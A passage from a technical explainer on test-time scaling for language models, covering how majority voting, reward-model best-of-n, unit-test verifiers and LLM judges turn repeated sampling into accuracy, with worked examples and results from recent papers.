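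The vote's accuracy on a question therefore tends to 1 if the modal answer is correct and to 0 if it is wrong. Its average over a benchmark tends to the modal ceiling, the share of questions whose modal answer is correct. The exception is an exact tie for first place. *Extending Test-Time Scaling* (2025) shows that if the correct answer and one wrong answer are equally likely, the correct one ends up ahead half the time.

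For the three invented questions, the expected accuracy of the vote with random tie-breaking is:

| | n = 1 | n = 3 | n = 5 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | 70% | 82.6% | 91.0% | 100% |
| Question 2 | 30% | 34.2% | 43.4% | 100% |
| Question 3 | 10% | 7.0% | 4.1% | 0% |
| Mean | 36.7% | 41.3% | 46.2% | 66.7% |

The worked example's five attempts gave a vote score of 66.7%, which equals the limit but is higher than five attempts would give on average. Under an absolute majority rule, the limit would fall to 1/3, because no answer to question 2 has a probability above 1/2 and the rule would eventually return no answer to that question.

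The vote tends to 100% on both question 1 and question 2, but it gets there much faster on question 1, where the margin is larger. *Inference Scaling Laws* gives a bound on the chance that the vote misses the modal answer. Take one rival and score each attempt +1 if it gives the modal answer, −1 if it gives the rival, and 0 otherwise. The average score is at least δ. For the rival to draw level, the total over n attempts must be zero or less, and Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far a sum of independent terms strays from its mean, puts the chance of that at no more than exp(−nδ²/2). Adding up over all the rivals gives

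P(vote misses the modal answer) ≤ |A|·exp(−nδ²/2),

where |A| is the number of possible answers. The error falls exponentially in n, but the rate depends on the square of the margin. Question 1 has four possible answers and a margin of 0.6, so 25 attempts are enough to guarantee an error below 5%. Question 2 has eight answers and a margin of 0.2, and the same guarantee takes 254 attempts. With a margin of 0.02 it would take about 25,000.

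These numbers are pessimistic. *Reasoning Planning for Language Models* (2025) uses a sharper bound for two competing answers, exp(−n(√p₁ − √p₂)²). Applied to each of the seven rivals on question 2, it reduces the 254 attempts to 93. The bound also shows how quickly the chance of a correct vote falls when the most common answer is wrong. On question 3, that chance is at most 1.5% after 20 attempts.

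### How high the modal ceiling is

Bay and Yearick measured the gap between coverage and voting by having Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a very small model, attempt each of the 500 competition problems in MATH-500 256 times. A single attempt was right about 27% of the time. Coverage reached 88%, but the vote levelled off at 45% after about 64 attempts. So on 43% of the problems, the model produced the correct answer at least once but the vote returned a different one.

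The model was right more than half the time on only 20% of the problems. The other 25 points of the vote's score came from problems like question 2, where the model is usually wrong but its wrong answers are spread out. On a typical problem, the attempts were spread over the equivalent of about 13 equally common answers, so voting worked here despite a large space of possible answers.

The majority answer can still change on some problems after the accuracy curve levels off. Where the top two answers are nearly tied, 256 attempts are too few to tell which one the model gives more often. Further attempts would change some of these majority answers from wrong to right and others from right to wrong, which can leave the average at 45%.

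Stronger models have higher ceilings. On GSM8K, Bay and Yearick found that voting took Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 77% to 87% and Llama-3-70B-Instruct from 93% to 97%, with coverage close to 100% for both. Komiyama, Oba and Oyamada (2025), in *Best-of-∞*, estimated the limit for 11 open reasoning models from at least 80 attempts per question. Their title refers to majority voting with unlimited attempts and has nothing to do with an oracle. Four of the models are shown here, with the accuracy of one attempt followed by the limit of the vote:

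| | AIME 2025 | GPQA Diamond | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 74.4%, 90.0% | 64.2%, 72.2% | 92.8%, 96.0% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 64.3%, 83.3% | 65.8%, 72.7% | 87.8%, 94.4% |
| MetaStone-S1-32B | 74.7%, 80.0% | 67.0%, 70.7% | 94.7%, 95.0% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 85.8%, 90.0% | 72.0%, 73.2% | 95.4%, 96.0% |

The majority-vote limit was higher than single-attempt accuracy in all 35 model-benchmark combinations that Komiyama and colleagues report. They removed unreadable answers first, which they say helped some of the weaker models. AIME has only 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 percentage points. The gains are smaller on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each. Even the best model's most common answer is wrong on more than a quarter of these questions.

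Reasoning makes a model's wrong answers more likely to agree, but it also reduces the number of questions on which most attempts are wrong. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, ran two Qwen3 models with reasoning mode on and off, keeping the weights identical, and drew eight attempts at each of 1,171 questions. For the 8B model on MATH-500, turning reasoning on raised the chance that two wrong attempts at the same problem gave the same answer from 38% to 51%, and this chance rose in all ten comparisons of model size and benchmark. This makes voting less useful on the questions where it could matter, which are those with fewer than half the attempts right. However, the share of these questions also fell, from 36.9% to 13.6% on average.

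On MATH-500, voting over eight attempts raised accuracy by 1.1 points for reasoning models, which started at 94.8% to 96.4%, and by 3.5 points for the others, which started at 84.4% to 90.2%. It eliminated about a quarter of the errors in each group. The vote was almost never wrong on a question that a model usually answered correctly.

When the majority vote among reasoning models' attempts is wrong, choosing a different attempt may not help. Ma and Zhang (2026), in *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, took votes over 16 attempts by three open reasoning models at 150 competition problems, and found that when the vote was wrong, the correct answer was often missing from all 16.

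### When voting lowers accuracy

On any question where the modal answer is wrong but the correct one is possible, voting with many attempts does worse than a single attempt. Whether a benchmark's average falls too depends on the mix of questions. Suppose a model faces yes-or-no questions and has a 90% chance of being right on 60% of them and a 40% chance on the rest:

| | n = 1 | n = 3 | n = 5 | n = 25 | Limit |
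|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions with p = 90% | 90% | 97.2% | 99.1% | 100.0% | 100% |
| Questions with p = 40% | 40% | 35.2% | 31.7% | 15.4% | 0% |
| Benchmark | 70% | 72.4% | 72.2% | 66.2% | 60% |

As votes are added, accuracy rises at first and then falls below that of a single attempt. The factor [p(1 − p)]^m in Condorcet's theorem explains this. It shrinks quickly when p is far from 1/2, so the easy questions make almost all their gains within a few votes, while the hard ones, whose p is closer to 1/2, keep losing accuracy for much longer. If the easy questions were instead the ones with p close to 1/2, accuracy could fall first and rise later.

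*Are More LM Calls All You Need?* (Chen, Davis and colleagues, 2024) reports this rise and fall for majority votes over GPT-3.5's answers to high-school physics questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test. With more attempts, accuracy rose on the questions the vote would eventually get right and fell on the rest.

Bahuguna counted how many individual questions voting harms. He asked two small models without a reasoning mode, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B, each GPQA Diamond question at least 64 times, and called a question harmed if a vote over 64 attempts had a lower expected accuracy than one attempt. He used 47 questions to form his hypotheses and registered his predictions before analysing the other 151, where he predicted that voting would harm at least a third of the questions. It harmed 60.3% for Qwen and 65.6% for Llama. On all 198 questions:

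| | One attempt | Vote over 64 | Questions harmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.2% | 36.9% | 56.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | 27.3% | 31.3% | 65.7% |

Average accuracy can rise even when voting lowers accuracy on most questions, because the possible gains are larger than the possible losses. A wrong answer can be the most common only if the correct one has a probability below 50%, so voting can lower accuracy on a question by at most 50 points. With four options, the correct answer can be the most common with a probability just above 25%, so voting can raise accuracy by up to 75 points. The results were within these limits: the largest losses were 47 points for Qwen and 46 for Llama, and the largest gains were 66 points for Qwen and 70 for Llama.

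The harm is real, but the headline figure needs some care because it gives a question that drops from 5% to 0 the same weight as one that drops from 47%. The confidence interval for Qwen runs from 49.5% to 63.6%, so the true figure could be just under half, and Llama was already barely better than guessing. GPQA's wrong options are also designed to be plausible, which makes a popular wrong answer more likely. The rise in Qwen's average is shaky because it came from the 47 exploratory questions, which were easier. On the other 151, the average stayed at 31.8%.

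With only a few votes, a question can also go wrong by chance. Yang and colleagues compared a vote over five attempts with the greedy answer, for two models of at most a billion parameters, each at full precision and compressed to 4 bits. Voting helps when it turns a wrong greedy answer into a right one and harms when it does the reverse, so

accuracy of the vote = greedy accuracy + help rate − harm rate.

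Three of their eight results show the range:

| | Greedy | Helped | Harmed | Vote over 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B, GSM8K | 37.5% | 11.0% | 4.0% | 44.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-0.5B, GSM8K | 39.0% | 12.0% | 10.5% | 40.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-0.5B in 4 bits, MATH-500 | 12.5% | 4.0% | 7.0% | 9.5% |

Voting lowered accuracy only in the last of the eight rows, where it harmed 14 of the 200 problems and helped 8. If harm and help were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur more than a quarter of the time, so this result alone is weak evidence that voting was worse than greedy decoding.

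In 80% to 90% of the harmful cases, the winning answer had at most two votes out of five. Yang and colleagues doubt that more attempts would help, since the correct answer was often among the five and lost anyway. But two votes out of five are weak evidence of which answer the model gives most often. On question 2 in the worked example, a vote over five attempts is wrong more than half the time, even though its accuracy approaches 100% as the number of attempts grows. More attempts would probably remove some of the harm they measured and make some of it permanent, depending on whether the correct answer is the most common one.

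The largest fall comes from web agents, where the vote decides something different. Lee, Erdogan and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Test-Time Scaling for WebAgents*, had the open model gpt-oss-120b propose several possible actions at each step of a task, such as clicking a button or typing into a form, and carried out the most common one. On the 300 tasks of Online-Mind2Web, the success rate fell steadily as the number of proposals grew:

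| Proposals per step | Online-Mind2Web | WebArena-Lite |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.6% | 38.8% |
| 5 | 20.2% | 42.4% |
| 10 | 17.9% | 43.2% |
| 20 | 15.1% | 43.0% |

Lee and colleagues think the likely cause is that similar actions with different wording split the vote, although they used a model to merge equivalent actions before counting. Online-Mind2Web tasks are also longer, averaging 17 steps, so a popular but wrong action has more chances to make the run fail. The vote at each step still converges to the most common action, but choosing that action every time need not produce the most common outcome, or a good one. The Online-Mind2Web figures come from a single run at each setting.

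### Deciding when to vote

If voting helps on some questions and harms on others, the obvious improvement is to vote only where it helps. To estimate how much this could gain, Bahuguna used an oracle that chooses the best number of votes for each question, from 1 to 64, using the answer key. This oracle is much weaker than the one in best-of-n, because it can't pick out a correct attempt. In the three-question example with unlimited attempts, it would vote on questions 1 and 2 and take a single attempt at question 3, for a score of 70% instead of 66.7%.

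On GPQA Diamond, the oracle scored 48.6% for Qwen and 44.0% for Llama, 14 and 17 points above a single attempt. These figures are too high because the oracle chooses the number of votes using the same attempts it is scored on, so it benefits from lucky draws. When Bahuguna chose the number of votes on one half of the attempts and scored it on the other half, with a maximum of 32 votes, the oracle's score fell by 2.2 points for Qwen and 2.6 for Llama. Allowing for the 64-vote option as well, he estimates a realistic gain over a single attempt of 10 to 12 points for Qwen and 11 to 14 for Llama.

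None of the rules he tried without the answer key came close. One drew eight attempts, stopped if at least 75% of them agreed, and otherwise voted over 64. It scored 36.8% and 31.2%, almost exactly the same as always voting over 64, with about a third fewer attempts. None of the 22 versions of this rule did meaningfully better. When eight attempts mostly agree, voting over 64 will usually give the same answer, so stopping early saves attempts but rarely changes the result. To improve accuracy, the rule would need a way to detect when the leading answer is wrong, which isn't possible from the vote counts alone.

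Another rule used the model's average uncertainty over all the tokens in an attempt. It also matched a plain baseline, which was a single attempt for Qwen and the full vote for Llama. Only one of the about 600 tokens in an attempt was the answer, so the average mostly measured how predictable the prose was.

Chen, Davis and colleagues more modestly suggest using a small sample to estimate the one number of votes that works best for a whole benchmark. Bahuguna reconstructed a version of this for individual questions and at first reported that it beat a simple baseline when given eight attempts. He withdrew the claim after repeating the analysis with 20 random seeds, because the advantage held in 14 of them and he had required 16 in advance.

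### What the modal ceiling limits

A real system can achieve the majority-vote score, because voting needs no answer key, only n attempts and a way to tell whether two answers match. The modal ceiling is the accuracy that voting approaches as n grows, if the answer distribution stays fixed. It is not an upper bound on accuracy. Voting with a small n can exceed it, as in the yes-or-no example above, where three votes score 72.4% and the limit is 60%. A method that uses anything besides frequency, or that changes the distribution, can also exceed it.

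Majority voting can use more than the frequency of each answer by giving some votes more weight. Longer attempts tend to be wrong more often, and Parascandolo, Sangineto and colleagues (2026) use this to weight votes in *Frustratingly Easy Majority Voting Using Length Conditioning*. They report consistent gains over the plain vote on several models and benchmarks. Althoubi tested seven weighting methods, including one that used length, in 280 combinations of method, model and benchmark, and found no such gain. The weighted vote chose the same answer as the plain vote 98.5% of the time. Parascandolo and colleagues adapt their weights to the unlabelled test questions, which may explain some of the difference. A reward model can also help determine which attempt to trust.

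New evidence can help even when none of the sampled answers is correct. Ma and Zhang let the result of an executed program replace the majority answer, and this corrected more errors than it introduced at every threshold they tried.

Changing the answer distribution can raise or lower the limit on majority-vote accuracy. *On the Effect of Sampling Diversity in Scaling LLM Inference* (2025) points out that more varied attempts can raise coverage but lower majority-vote accuracy if the correct answer is no longer the most common one. Mixing models can raise the limit. On AIME 2025, Komiyama and colleagues found a limit of 90.0% for GPT-OSS-20B and 73.0% for Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2, but 93.3% for a weighted mixture of the two, a gain of one problem out of 30 over the better model. A mixture can improve on both models because the correct answer can be the most common one overall even when a different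 wrong answer leads in each model.

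## Choosing an answer without the answer key

With five attempts at each of the three invented questions, expected coverage is 74.6%, but the majority vote is right only 46.2% of the time. The selection gap is coverage minus the accuracy of the method that picks the answer, which here is 28.4 points. It is the share of questions on which the model produced a correct answer but the system returned a wrong one. A deployed system can close the gap completely only with a perfect verifier, which would choose as well as the oracle but without the answer key.

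Some papers report the share of the gap that a selector closes, but they measure it from different starting points. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, measures from a random pick and calls this share the recovery rate. *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026) measures from the majority vote and calls it conversion efficiency. A selector that scored 60% on the invented questions would have a recovery rate of (60 − 36.7)/(74.6 − 36.7), or 61%, and a conversion efficiency of (60 − 46.2)/(74.6 − 46.2), or 49%.

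### Proof checkers and unit tests

Proof checkers such as Lean come closest to a perfect verifier. Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from its rules, so a wrong proof does not pass. It might fail to confirm a correct proof within a time limit, but Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) point out in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* that this matters less, because the system can generate more attempts. A real system can therefore turn coverage into accuracy on formal proofs. The guarantee covers only the formal statement, so someone still has to translate the original problem correctly.

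Unit tests check a program's outputs on only a few chosen inputs, so a program can pass them all and still be wrong on others. Tests can also reject correct programs. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3% of the issues in SWE-bench Lite have test suites that give inconsistent results on the same code, and some of these suites occasionally reject the benchmark's own reference fix. On CodeContests, 35 of the 122 problems with Python solutions have a listed correct solution that fails the tests. Some of those problems allow several correct outputs, but the tests accept only one.

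A benchmark's tests are also often unavailable in practice. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct reached 56% coverage on SWE-bench with 250 attempts, but the benchmark hides its tests from the model, so a system would need its own tests to match that figure as a success rate on new software issues. Most other questions have no tests to run, so the system has to rely on votes, a reward model or another model's judgement.

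### Votes and reward models on MATH

Brown and colleagues drew 10,000 attempts per problem on MATH and tried three ways of choosing an answer: a majority vote, reward-model best-of-n, and a vote weighted by reward-model score. Between 100 and 10,000 attempts, the coverage of Llama-3-8B-Instruct rose from 82.9% to 98.44%, while the accuracy of the method that improved most rose only from 40.50% to 41.41%. Even for that method, the gap between coverage and accuracy grew from 42 to 57 points.

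A reward model scores each attempt separately, so unlike a majority vote, it could in principle pick out a rare correct answer. The test used ArmoRM-Llama3-8B, which ranked high on a leaderboard for judging reasoning, but accuracy still levelled off at around 100 attempts.

Better verifiers might not close the whole gap, because some correct answers come from bad reasoning. *Systems and Methods for Improving Large Language Models with Increased Inference Compute* (Brown, 2025), an Oxford thesis, reports a manual check of MATH attempts that ended in the correct answer. On problems that the models solved in fewer than 10% of attempts, only 21 of 63 such attempts had correct reasoning. A careful verifier could reasonably reject the other 42, but the oracle counts them as correct. On the easier GSM8K problems, most of the reasoning was sound even when correct answers were rare.

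### Why the highest score can be wrong

Reward-model best-of-n returns a correct answer only if the best-rated correct attempt scores higher than the best-rated wrong one. More attempts raise both top scores. *Majority of the Bests* (Rakhsha, Madan and colleagues, 2025) describes a mathematics question that Qwen2.5-3B answers correctly 30% of the time. Best-of-n with ArmoRM raised the chance of a correct answer, but it stayed below 80% even for large n. Across 500 mathematics questions, best-of-64 had between a 10% and a 90% chance of being right on about 175, so the result there depended heavily on which attempts were sampled.

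More attempts can even make the result worse, because what matters at large n is which attempts get the very highest scores. Suppose that 30% of attempts are correct and score 0.8, 69% are wrong and score 0.5, and 1% are wrong in a way that earns 0.9. Best-of-n then succeeds if there is at least one correct attempt and none of the 0.9 kind, which has probability 0.99^n − 0.69^n:

| n | 1 | 5 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
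|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a correct answer | 30% | 79.5% | 88.0% | 36.6% | 0.0% |

This reward model scores the correct attempt above the wrong one in nearly every pair, but it still fails almost every time it chooses from 1,000 attempts. Researchers call this reward over-optimisation. *Best-of-Majority* (Di, Ji and colleagues, 2026) reports a milder version on AIME 2024, where best-of-n accuracy tended to fall as n rose from 100 to 2,000.

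### What false positives do as n grows

With a verifier that only passes or fails each attempt, the system can keep sampling until one passes. Let p be the chance that an attempt is correct, t the chance that a correct attempt passes, and f the chance that a wrong one does. Each attempt then has three possible outcomes. It is correct and passes with probability pt, it is wrong and passes with probability (1 − p)f, and otherwise the system draws again. The accuracy of the accepted attempt is therefore

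pt / (pt + (1 − p)f).

The number of attempts does not appear in this formula, so an accepted attempt is no more likely to be correct when more are drawn. Drawing more only makes it more likely that one passes. If a is the denominator, the chance of returning a correct answer within n attempts is the fraction above times 1 − (1 − a)^n. This chance rises towards the fraction as n grows but never exceeds it.

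If f is zero, the limit is 100% for any t above zero, and a verifier that misses correct attempts only makes the search longer. With false positives, it helps to think in odds. Dividing the chance of a correct acceptance by the chance of a wrong one gives p/(1 − p) × t/f, so a verifier with t = 100% and f = 1% improves the odds by a factor of 100. That is plenty for an ordinary question and far too little for a very hard one:

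| Chance that an attempt is correct | Accuracy when f = 10% | Accuracy when f = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 70% (question 1) | 95.9% | 99.6% |
| 30% (question 2) | 81.1% | 97.7% |
| 10% (question 3) | 52.6% | 91.7% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.1% |

Coverage on the last row reaches 99.995% after 10,000 attempts, but even the better verifier accepts ten wrong attempts for every correct one. Rerunning the tests does not help, because a wrong program that passed once will normally pass again.

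### Weaker models resampled against unit tests

Stroebl and colleagues measured false positives, meaning incorrect programs that the verifier accepted, on HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short Python tasks. They used the original tests as the verifier and other researchers' extended versions, which have many more tests, as the answer key. One accepted program was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list, but it also cut off their decimals. It passed because the original tests contained only integers.

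The experiment used at least 200 sampled programs per task for HumanEval and 50 for MBPP, from models ranging from Cohere's small Command Light to GPT-4o. The lower a model's single-attempt accuracy, the larger the share of wrong programs among those the tests accepted, and the relationship was roughly linear across model families. For many of the weaker models, accepted programs were correct less often than GPT-4o's single attempts, so no number of attempts checked by these tests would let those models match GPT-4o.

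Stroebl and colleagues speculate that weaker models write more fragile code because they understand the tasks less well. The formula predicts the same pattern without that assumption, because if f is the same for every model, a lower p means that a larger share of the accepted programs is wrong. The effect came largely from tasks with weak tests. On 70 of the 150 HumanEval tasks the researchers kept, more than 10% of the accepted programs were wrong.

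They then asked how many attempts are worthwhile if a wrong program does damage. A correct program earned 1 point, a wrong program that passed lost a fixed number of points, and finding nothing that passed scored 0. Sampling had no penalty. With a loss of 4 points, the best limit on attempts was 5 or fewer for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models in the comparison.

The reason is that easy tasks produce a passing program early, so the tasks that remain are mostly hard ones, where false positives are more common. In the paper's theoretical model, with values measured for Llama 3.1 8B, 58% of tasks are easy and the model solves them 87% of the time, while it solves the other 42% only 13% of the time. The tests pass every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones. An accepted program is therefore right 96% of the time on an easy task and 37% on a hard one. If the first attempt fails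 the tests, there is an 83% chance that the task is hard, and after two failures it is 97%. These values give the expected number of points that each further attempt adds:

| Loss from a wrong program | First attempt | Second | Third | Best maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | +0.482 | +0.042 | +0.001 | 3 |
| 1 | +0.449 | +0.023 | −0.011 | 2 |
| 2 | +0.339 | −0.038 | −0.050 | 1 |
| 10 | −0.543 | −0.530 | −0.363 | 0 |

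The low optimum depends on the loss. In this example, an attempt at a hard task adds 0.13 points from correct programs and subtracts 0.2175 times the loss, so continuing is always worthwhile if the loss is below about 0.6. The measured optimum also varied by model. For Code Llama and Command models, the false positive rate rose more gradually, and the best number of attempts was much higher when the loss was small. Stroebl and colleagues could not explain the difference.

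### Combining votes with scores

Majority voting chooses an answer only by how often it appears, while reward-model best-of-n chooses only by the scored quality of each attempt. Two recent methods combine the two.

Majority-of-the-Bests, proposed by Rakhsha and colleagues, treats the result of best-of-n as random and estimates its most likely value. It draws m attempts with replacement from the N already generated and records the answer of the highest-scoring one. It repeats this many times, typically 10,000, and returns the answer recorded most often. The resampling requires no new text from the language model.

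The group size, m, determines how much the method relies on votes and how much on scores. With m = 1, the method is a plain majority vote, and with a very large m it always returns the top-scoring attempt. In the worked example, the five attempts at question 3 were B, A, B, B and D. Suppose the reward model rates A highest and D lowest. With groups of two, A scores highest in 36% of groups and B in 60%, so the method returns B. With groups of four, A scores highest in 59% of groups, so the method returns A.

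If m equaled N, the top-scoring attempt would appear in, and win, at least 63% of the groups, so its answer would always be chosen, as in ordinary best-of-N. Rakhsha and colleagues prove that the estimated distribution converges to the true distribution for best-of-m if m grows with N but more slowly, and they find that m = √N works well. The proof guarantees a good estimate of the most likely winner, but that winner can still be a wrong answer.

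With 128 attempts, a version that chooses m automatically beat reward-model best-of-n in 25 of 30 combinations of model, reward model and benchmark. Three of the results on MATH-500 were:

| Model and reward model | Reward-model best-of-128 | Majority vote | Score-weighted vote | Majority-of-the-Bests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, ArmoRM | 51.6% | 60.7% | 62.9% | 62.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B, ArmoRM | 52.2% | 52.9% | 53.9% | 56.2% |
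| Qwen2.5-3B, GRM | 64.0% | 66.4% | 67.5% | 70.0% |

Best-of-n is a weak baseline here, since the plain vote also beats it in every row. The gain over the score-weighted vote, which takes just as little compute, is between zero and 2.5 points.

Best-of-Majority, from Di and colleagues, discards every answer whose share of the attempts is below a threshold α, then returns the remaining answer with the highest reward. The filter works because a reward model with a small average error can still be badly wrong about rare answers. If the mean squared error over all attempts is ε², an answer that makes up a share α of them can have a squared error of at most ε²/α, or the mean would exceed ε².

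The correct answer, which has probability p, passes the filter if α is somewhat below p. Di and colleagues prove that the expected shortfall from a perfect choice is then at most the reward model's error on the correct answer plus a constant times ε/√p, provided that N is a large enough multiple of 1/p. They also prove that no method can do better in the worst case, apart from constant and logarithmic factors. This method does not get worse as attempts are added, unlike best-of-n, whose worst-case shortfall grows with √N. Even a vote weighted by a perfect reward model can fail on the same kind of problem, because a bad answer can be common enough to make up for its low score.

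Nobody knows p in practice, so the threshold is a guess. For Qwen3-4B on MATH-500 with 500 attempts, reward-model best-of-n scored 83.6% and majority voting scored 86.4%. Best-of-Majority scored between 86.0% and 87.4% across five thresholds, so at best it answered five more of the 500 questions correctly than majority voting. Best-of-Majority is safer than best-of-n at large n, but its filter removes answers that appear once in thousands of attempts, including correct ones.

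### How much of the gap selectors close

On software tasks, Brown's thesis reports closing about half of the gap between a random pick and the oracle. The system, CodeMonkeys, used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write ten candidate fixes for each issue in SWE-bench Verified, together with a test script for each fix. The benchmark's own tests stayed hidden until the final scoring. Running every script on every fix gives a kind of vote, in which the fix that passes the most scripts wins:

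| How the system chose among ten fixes | Issues resolved | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 45.8% | 0% |
| A model read the fixes and chose one | 52.0% | 26% |
| Most test scripts passed | 53.0% | 30% |
| A model chose among the top three by tests | 55.6% | 41% |
| The same, but the model could write and run new tests | 57.4% | 48% |
| Oracle | 69.8% | 100% |

The method that gathered new evidence about the candidates worked best. It did less well on a mixed pool of CodeMonkeys' own choice and the fixes from four other leading systems. On that pool, a random pick scored 60.9%, the method 66.2% and the oracle 80.8%, so the method closed only 27% of the gap between a random pick and the oracle. It still beat the best single system in the pool, which scored 62.8%.

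Free-form answers are harder to judge because there is nothing to execute. Landesberg had GPT-5 rate four responses to each of 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. Picking the top-rated response achieved only 21.0% of the possible improvement in quality over a random pick, even though the judge's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores, which many developers would consider acceptable. Much of that correlation reflected which prompts got good responses overall, which doesn't help in choosing between responses to the same prompt. Within a prompt, the correlation was 0.27.

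Ties were another problem. GPT-5 could give any score from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 different values, and it gave two responses to the same prompt equal scores about two thirds of the time. In a separate test with pairs of responses, asking which one was better raised the recovery rate from 21.1% to 61.2%. Both figures are somewhat high because 500 of the 7,000 pairs were easy ones in which one response was deliberately unhelpful. *V1* (Singh, Li and colleagues, 2026) also found that, on code and mathematics, models judge their own solutions better in pairs than one at a time, with gains of up to 10%.

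A judge that does well on pairs may do worse on larger sets. *Time to REFLECT* (2026) found that judges of research agents' work were less accurate at picking the one sound run from a group with four to seven flawed ones than at picking it over a single flawed run. But *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) reports that selection on open-ended tasks kept improving with more responses, with the mean gain rising from 7.8 points for four responses to 17.2 for 40. Another language model graded the chosen responses, so some of that gain could come from preferences the judge and grader share.

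Better selection could still substantially improve the accuracy of the strongest models. *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation* (Buvanesh, Rouissi and colleagues, 2026) reports that on Terminal-Bench 4, a set of command-line tasks for agents, coverage with five attempts is 13.0 points above single-attempt accuracy for GPT-6 Astra and 20.9 points above it for Claude Fable 5.1.

SCORPIO has a model judge its own attempts. It randomly splits the attempts into groups of four, has the model score each group together, reshuffles and repeats, then averages each attempt's scores. With 128 attempts by Qwen3.5-4B and GPT-OSS-20B at mathematics, code and puzzles, it beat the best earlier method by up to 7 points. But its accuracy levelled off at an average of 14.3 points below coverage, however much judging the models did.

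To explain this, Buvanesh and colleagues look at pairs of one correct and one wrong attempt. Let q be the probability that the wrong attempt scores at least as high. Then

q = q² + q(1 − q),

where q² is the squared bias and q(1 − q) is the variance. Averaging over more rounds of scoring makes the ranking more consistent, which pushes q towards 0 or 1. The variance disappears either way, but a pair with q close to 1 is now wrong every time. The ranking converges to the judge's average opinion, much as a vote converges to the modal answer. By their estimate, bias makes up 91% to 99% of the ranking error that remains as the judging budget grows.

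The same thing happened with a much larger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. When it judged eight of its own attempts at each task in Terminal-Bench 2.1, its accuracy levelled off about 9 points below coverage. A judge with different biases may do better. In a preliminary experiment, having other models judge Qwen3.5-4B's work, instead of Qwen3.5-4B itself, reduced the bias in some cases.

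## What a best-of-n score does and does not bound

Real selectors usually fall well short of coverage, but evaluators often treat coverage as an estimate of how accurate a model could become. Reading it as a ceiling requires three premises:

1. A correct attempt shows that the model can solve the question.
2. Better selection or further training could make the model give that answer reliably.
3. With n attempts, the model has already solved every question it is able to solve.

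Coverage overstates what the model could achieve if correct attempts are lucky guesses, or if no selector can pick them out and no training method can make them more likely. It understates what the model could achieve if n is too small. On a single benchmark, a best-of-n score may be too high for some questions and too low for others.

### The case for a ceiling

Balachandran and colleagues make the argument explicitly. Their Microsoft Research study tested four conventional models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, and five reasoning models, including o1 and DeepSeek R1. The eight tasks included competition mathematics, the GPQA Diamond science questions, calendar planning, and questions about mazes and maps. They also included two classic search problems, 3SAT (finding true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula) and the travelling salesman problem (finding the shortest route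 that visits every city and returns to the start).

Most models attempted every question five times, and the best-of-5 score was higher than the average for every model on every task. On 3SAT, most models gained 10 to 15 points. Balachandran and colleagues take these gains as a sign of room for improvement, since at least one line of reasoning led to the correct answer. They treat best-of-n as a rough upper bound on what a conventional model could achieve if simple training taught it to pick the best of its own answers.

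The conventional-to-reasoning gap is the difference between the lowest best-of-5 score of any model and the highest average score. It was 3.5 points on GPQA Diamond and 5.5 on the map questions, and GPT-4o had the lowest best-of-5 score on both. If GPT-4o always picked the best of its five answers, it would therefore be nearly as accurate as the best reasoning model.

The gap was much wider on 3SAT, the travelling salesman problem and both competition mathematics sets. On 3SAT, o3-mini averaged 96.1% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 12.9%, so even a 15-point gain from best-of-5 would leave Claude 3.5 Sonnet below 30%. Balachandran and colleagues conclude that these tasks need either more attempts or training that gives feedback during the reasoning, not just at the end.

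With more attempts, up to 256 per problem, GPT-4o's best-of-n score rose from 42% to 95% on 100 easy travelling salesman problems, close to o1's score, but barely rose on 100 hard ones. On AIME 2025, each doubling of attempts added roughly the same number of points.

GPT-4o found the shortest route at least once on 95 out of 100 easy route problems, which is good evidence of hidden potential. But a system may still fail to return that route, because checking that a route is the shortest is as hard as finding it. A 3SAT answer is easier to check, since you only have to put the values into the formula.

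The same experiment also suggests that independent attempts may not set a ceiling. In a second version, the model revised its answer over several rounds using comments from a critic that knew the correct answer but did not reveal it. This helped o1 more than independent attempts with a perfect verifier did.

### When a correct answer is a guess

If a question has m possible answers and a program picks one at random each time, its coverage after n attempts is 1 − (1 − 1/m)^n:

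| Possible answers | n = 5 | n = 100 | n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, as on GPQA Diamond | 76.3% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| 30 | 15.6% | 96.6% | 100.0% |
| 1,000, as on AIME | 0.5% | 9.5% | 63.2% |

The top row undermines the GPQA result. The best reasoning models in the Microsoft study averaged 76% to 78% on GPQA Diamond, and GPT-4o's best-of-5 score was 3.5 points below the highest average, slightly less than five random guesses would score. GPT-4o was not guessing at random. A guesser has the same 25% chance on every question, which is the best case for coverage, whereas a real model repeats the same wrong answer on some questions. But because five random guesses would close the gap just as well, the narrow gap is poor evidence that GPT-4o could become as accurate as a reasoning model. The map questions, which had the other narrow gap, are also multiple choice.

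Guessing may have helped on the easy routes too, because small maps have few possible routes. Six cities allow only 60 round trips, so 256 random picks would include the shortest one about 99% of the time. With nine cities there are 20,160, and the chance falls to about 1%. GPT-4o's 42% at the start is far better than chance on either map, but some of the later rise could be luck.

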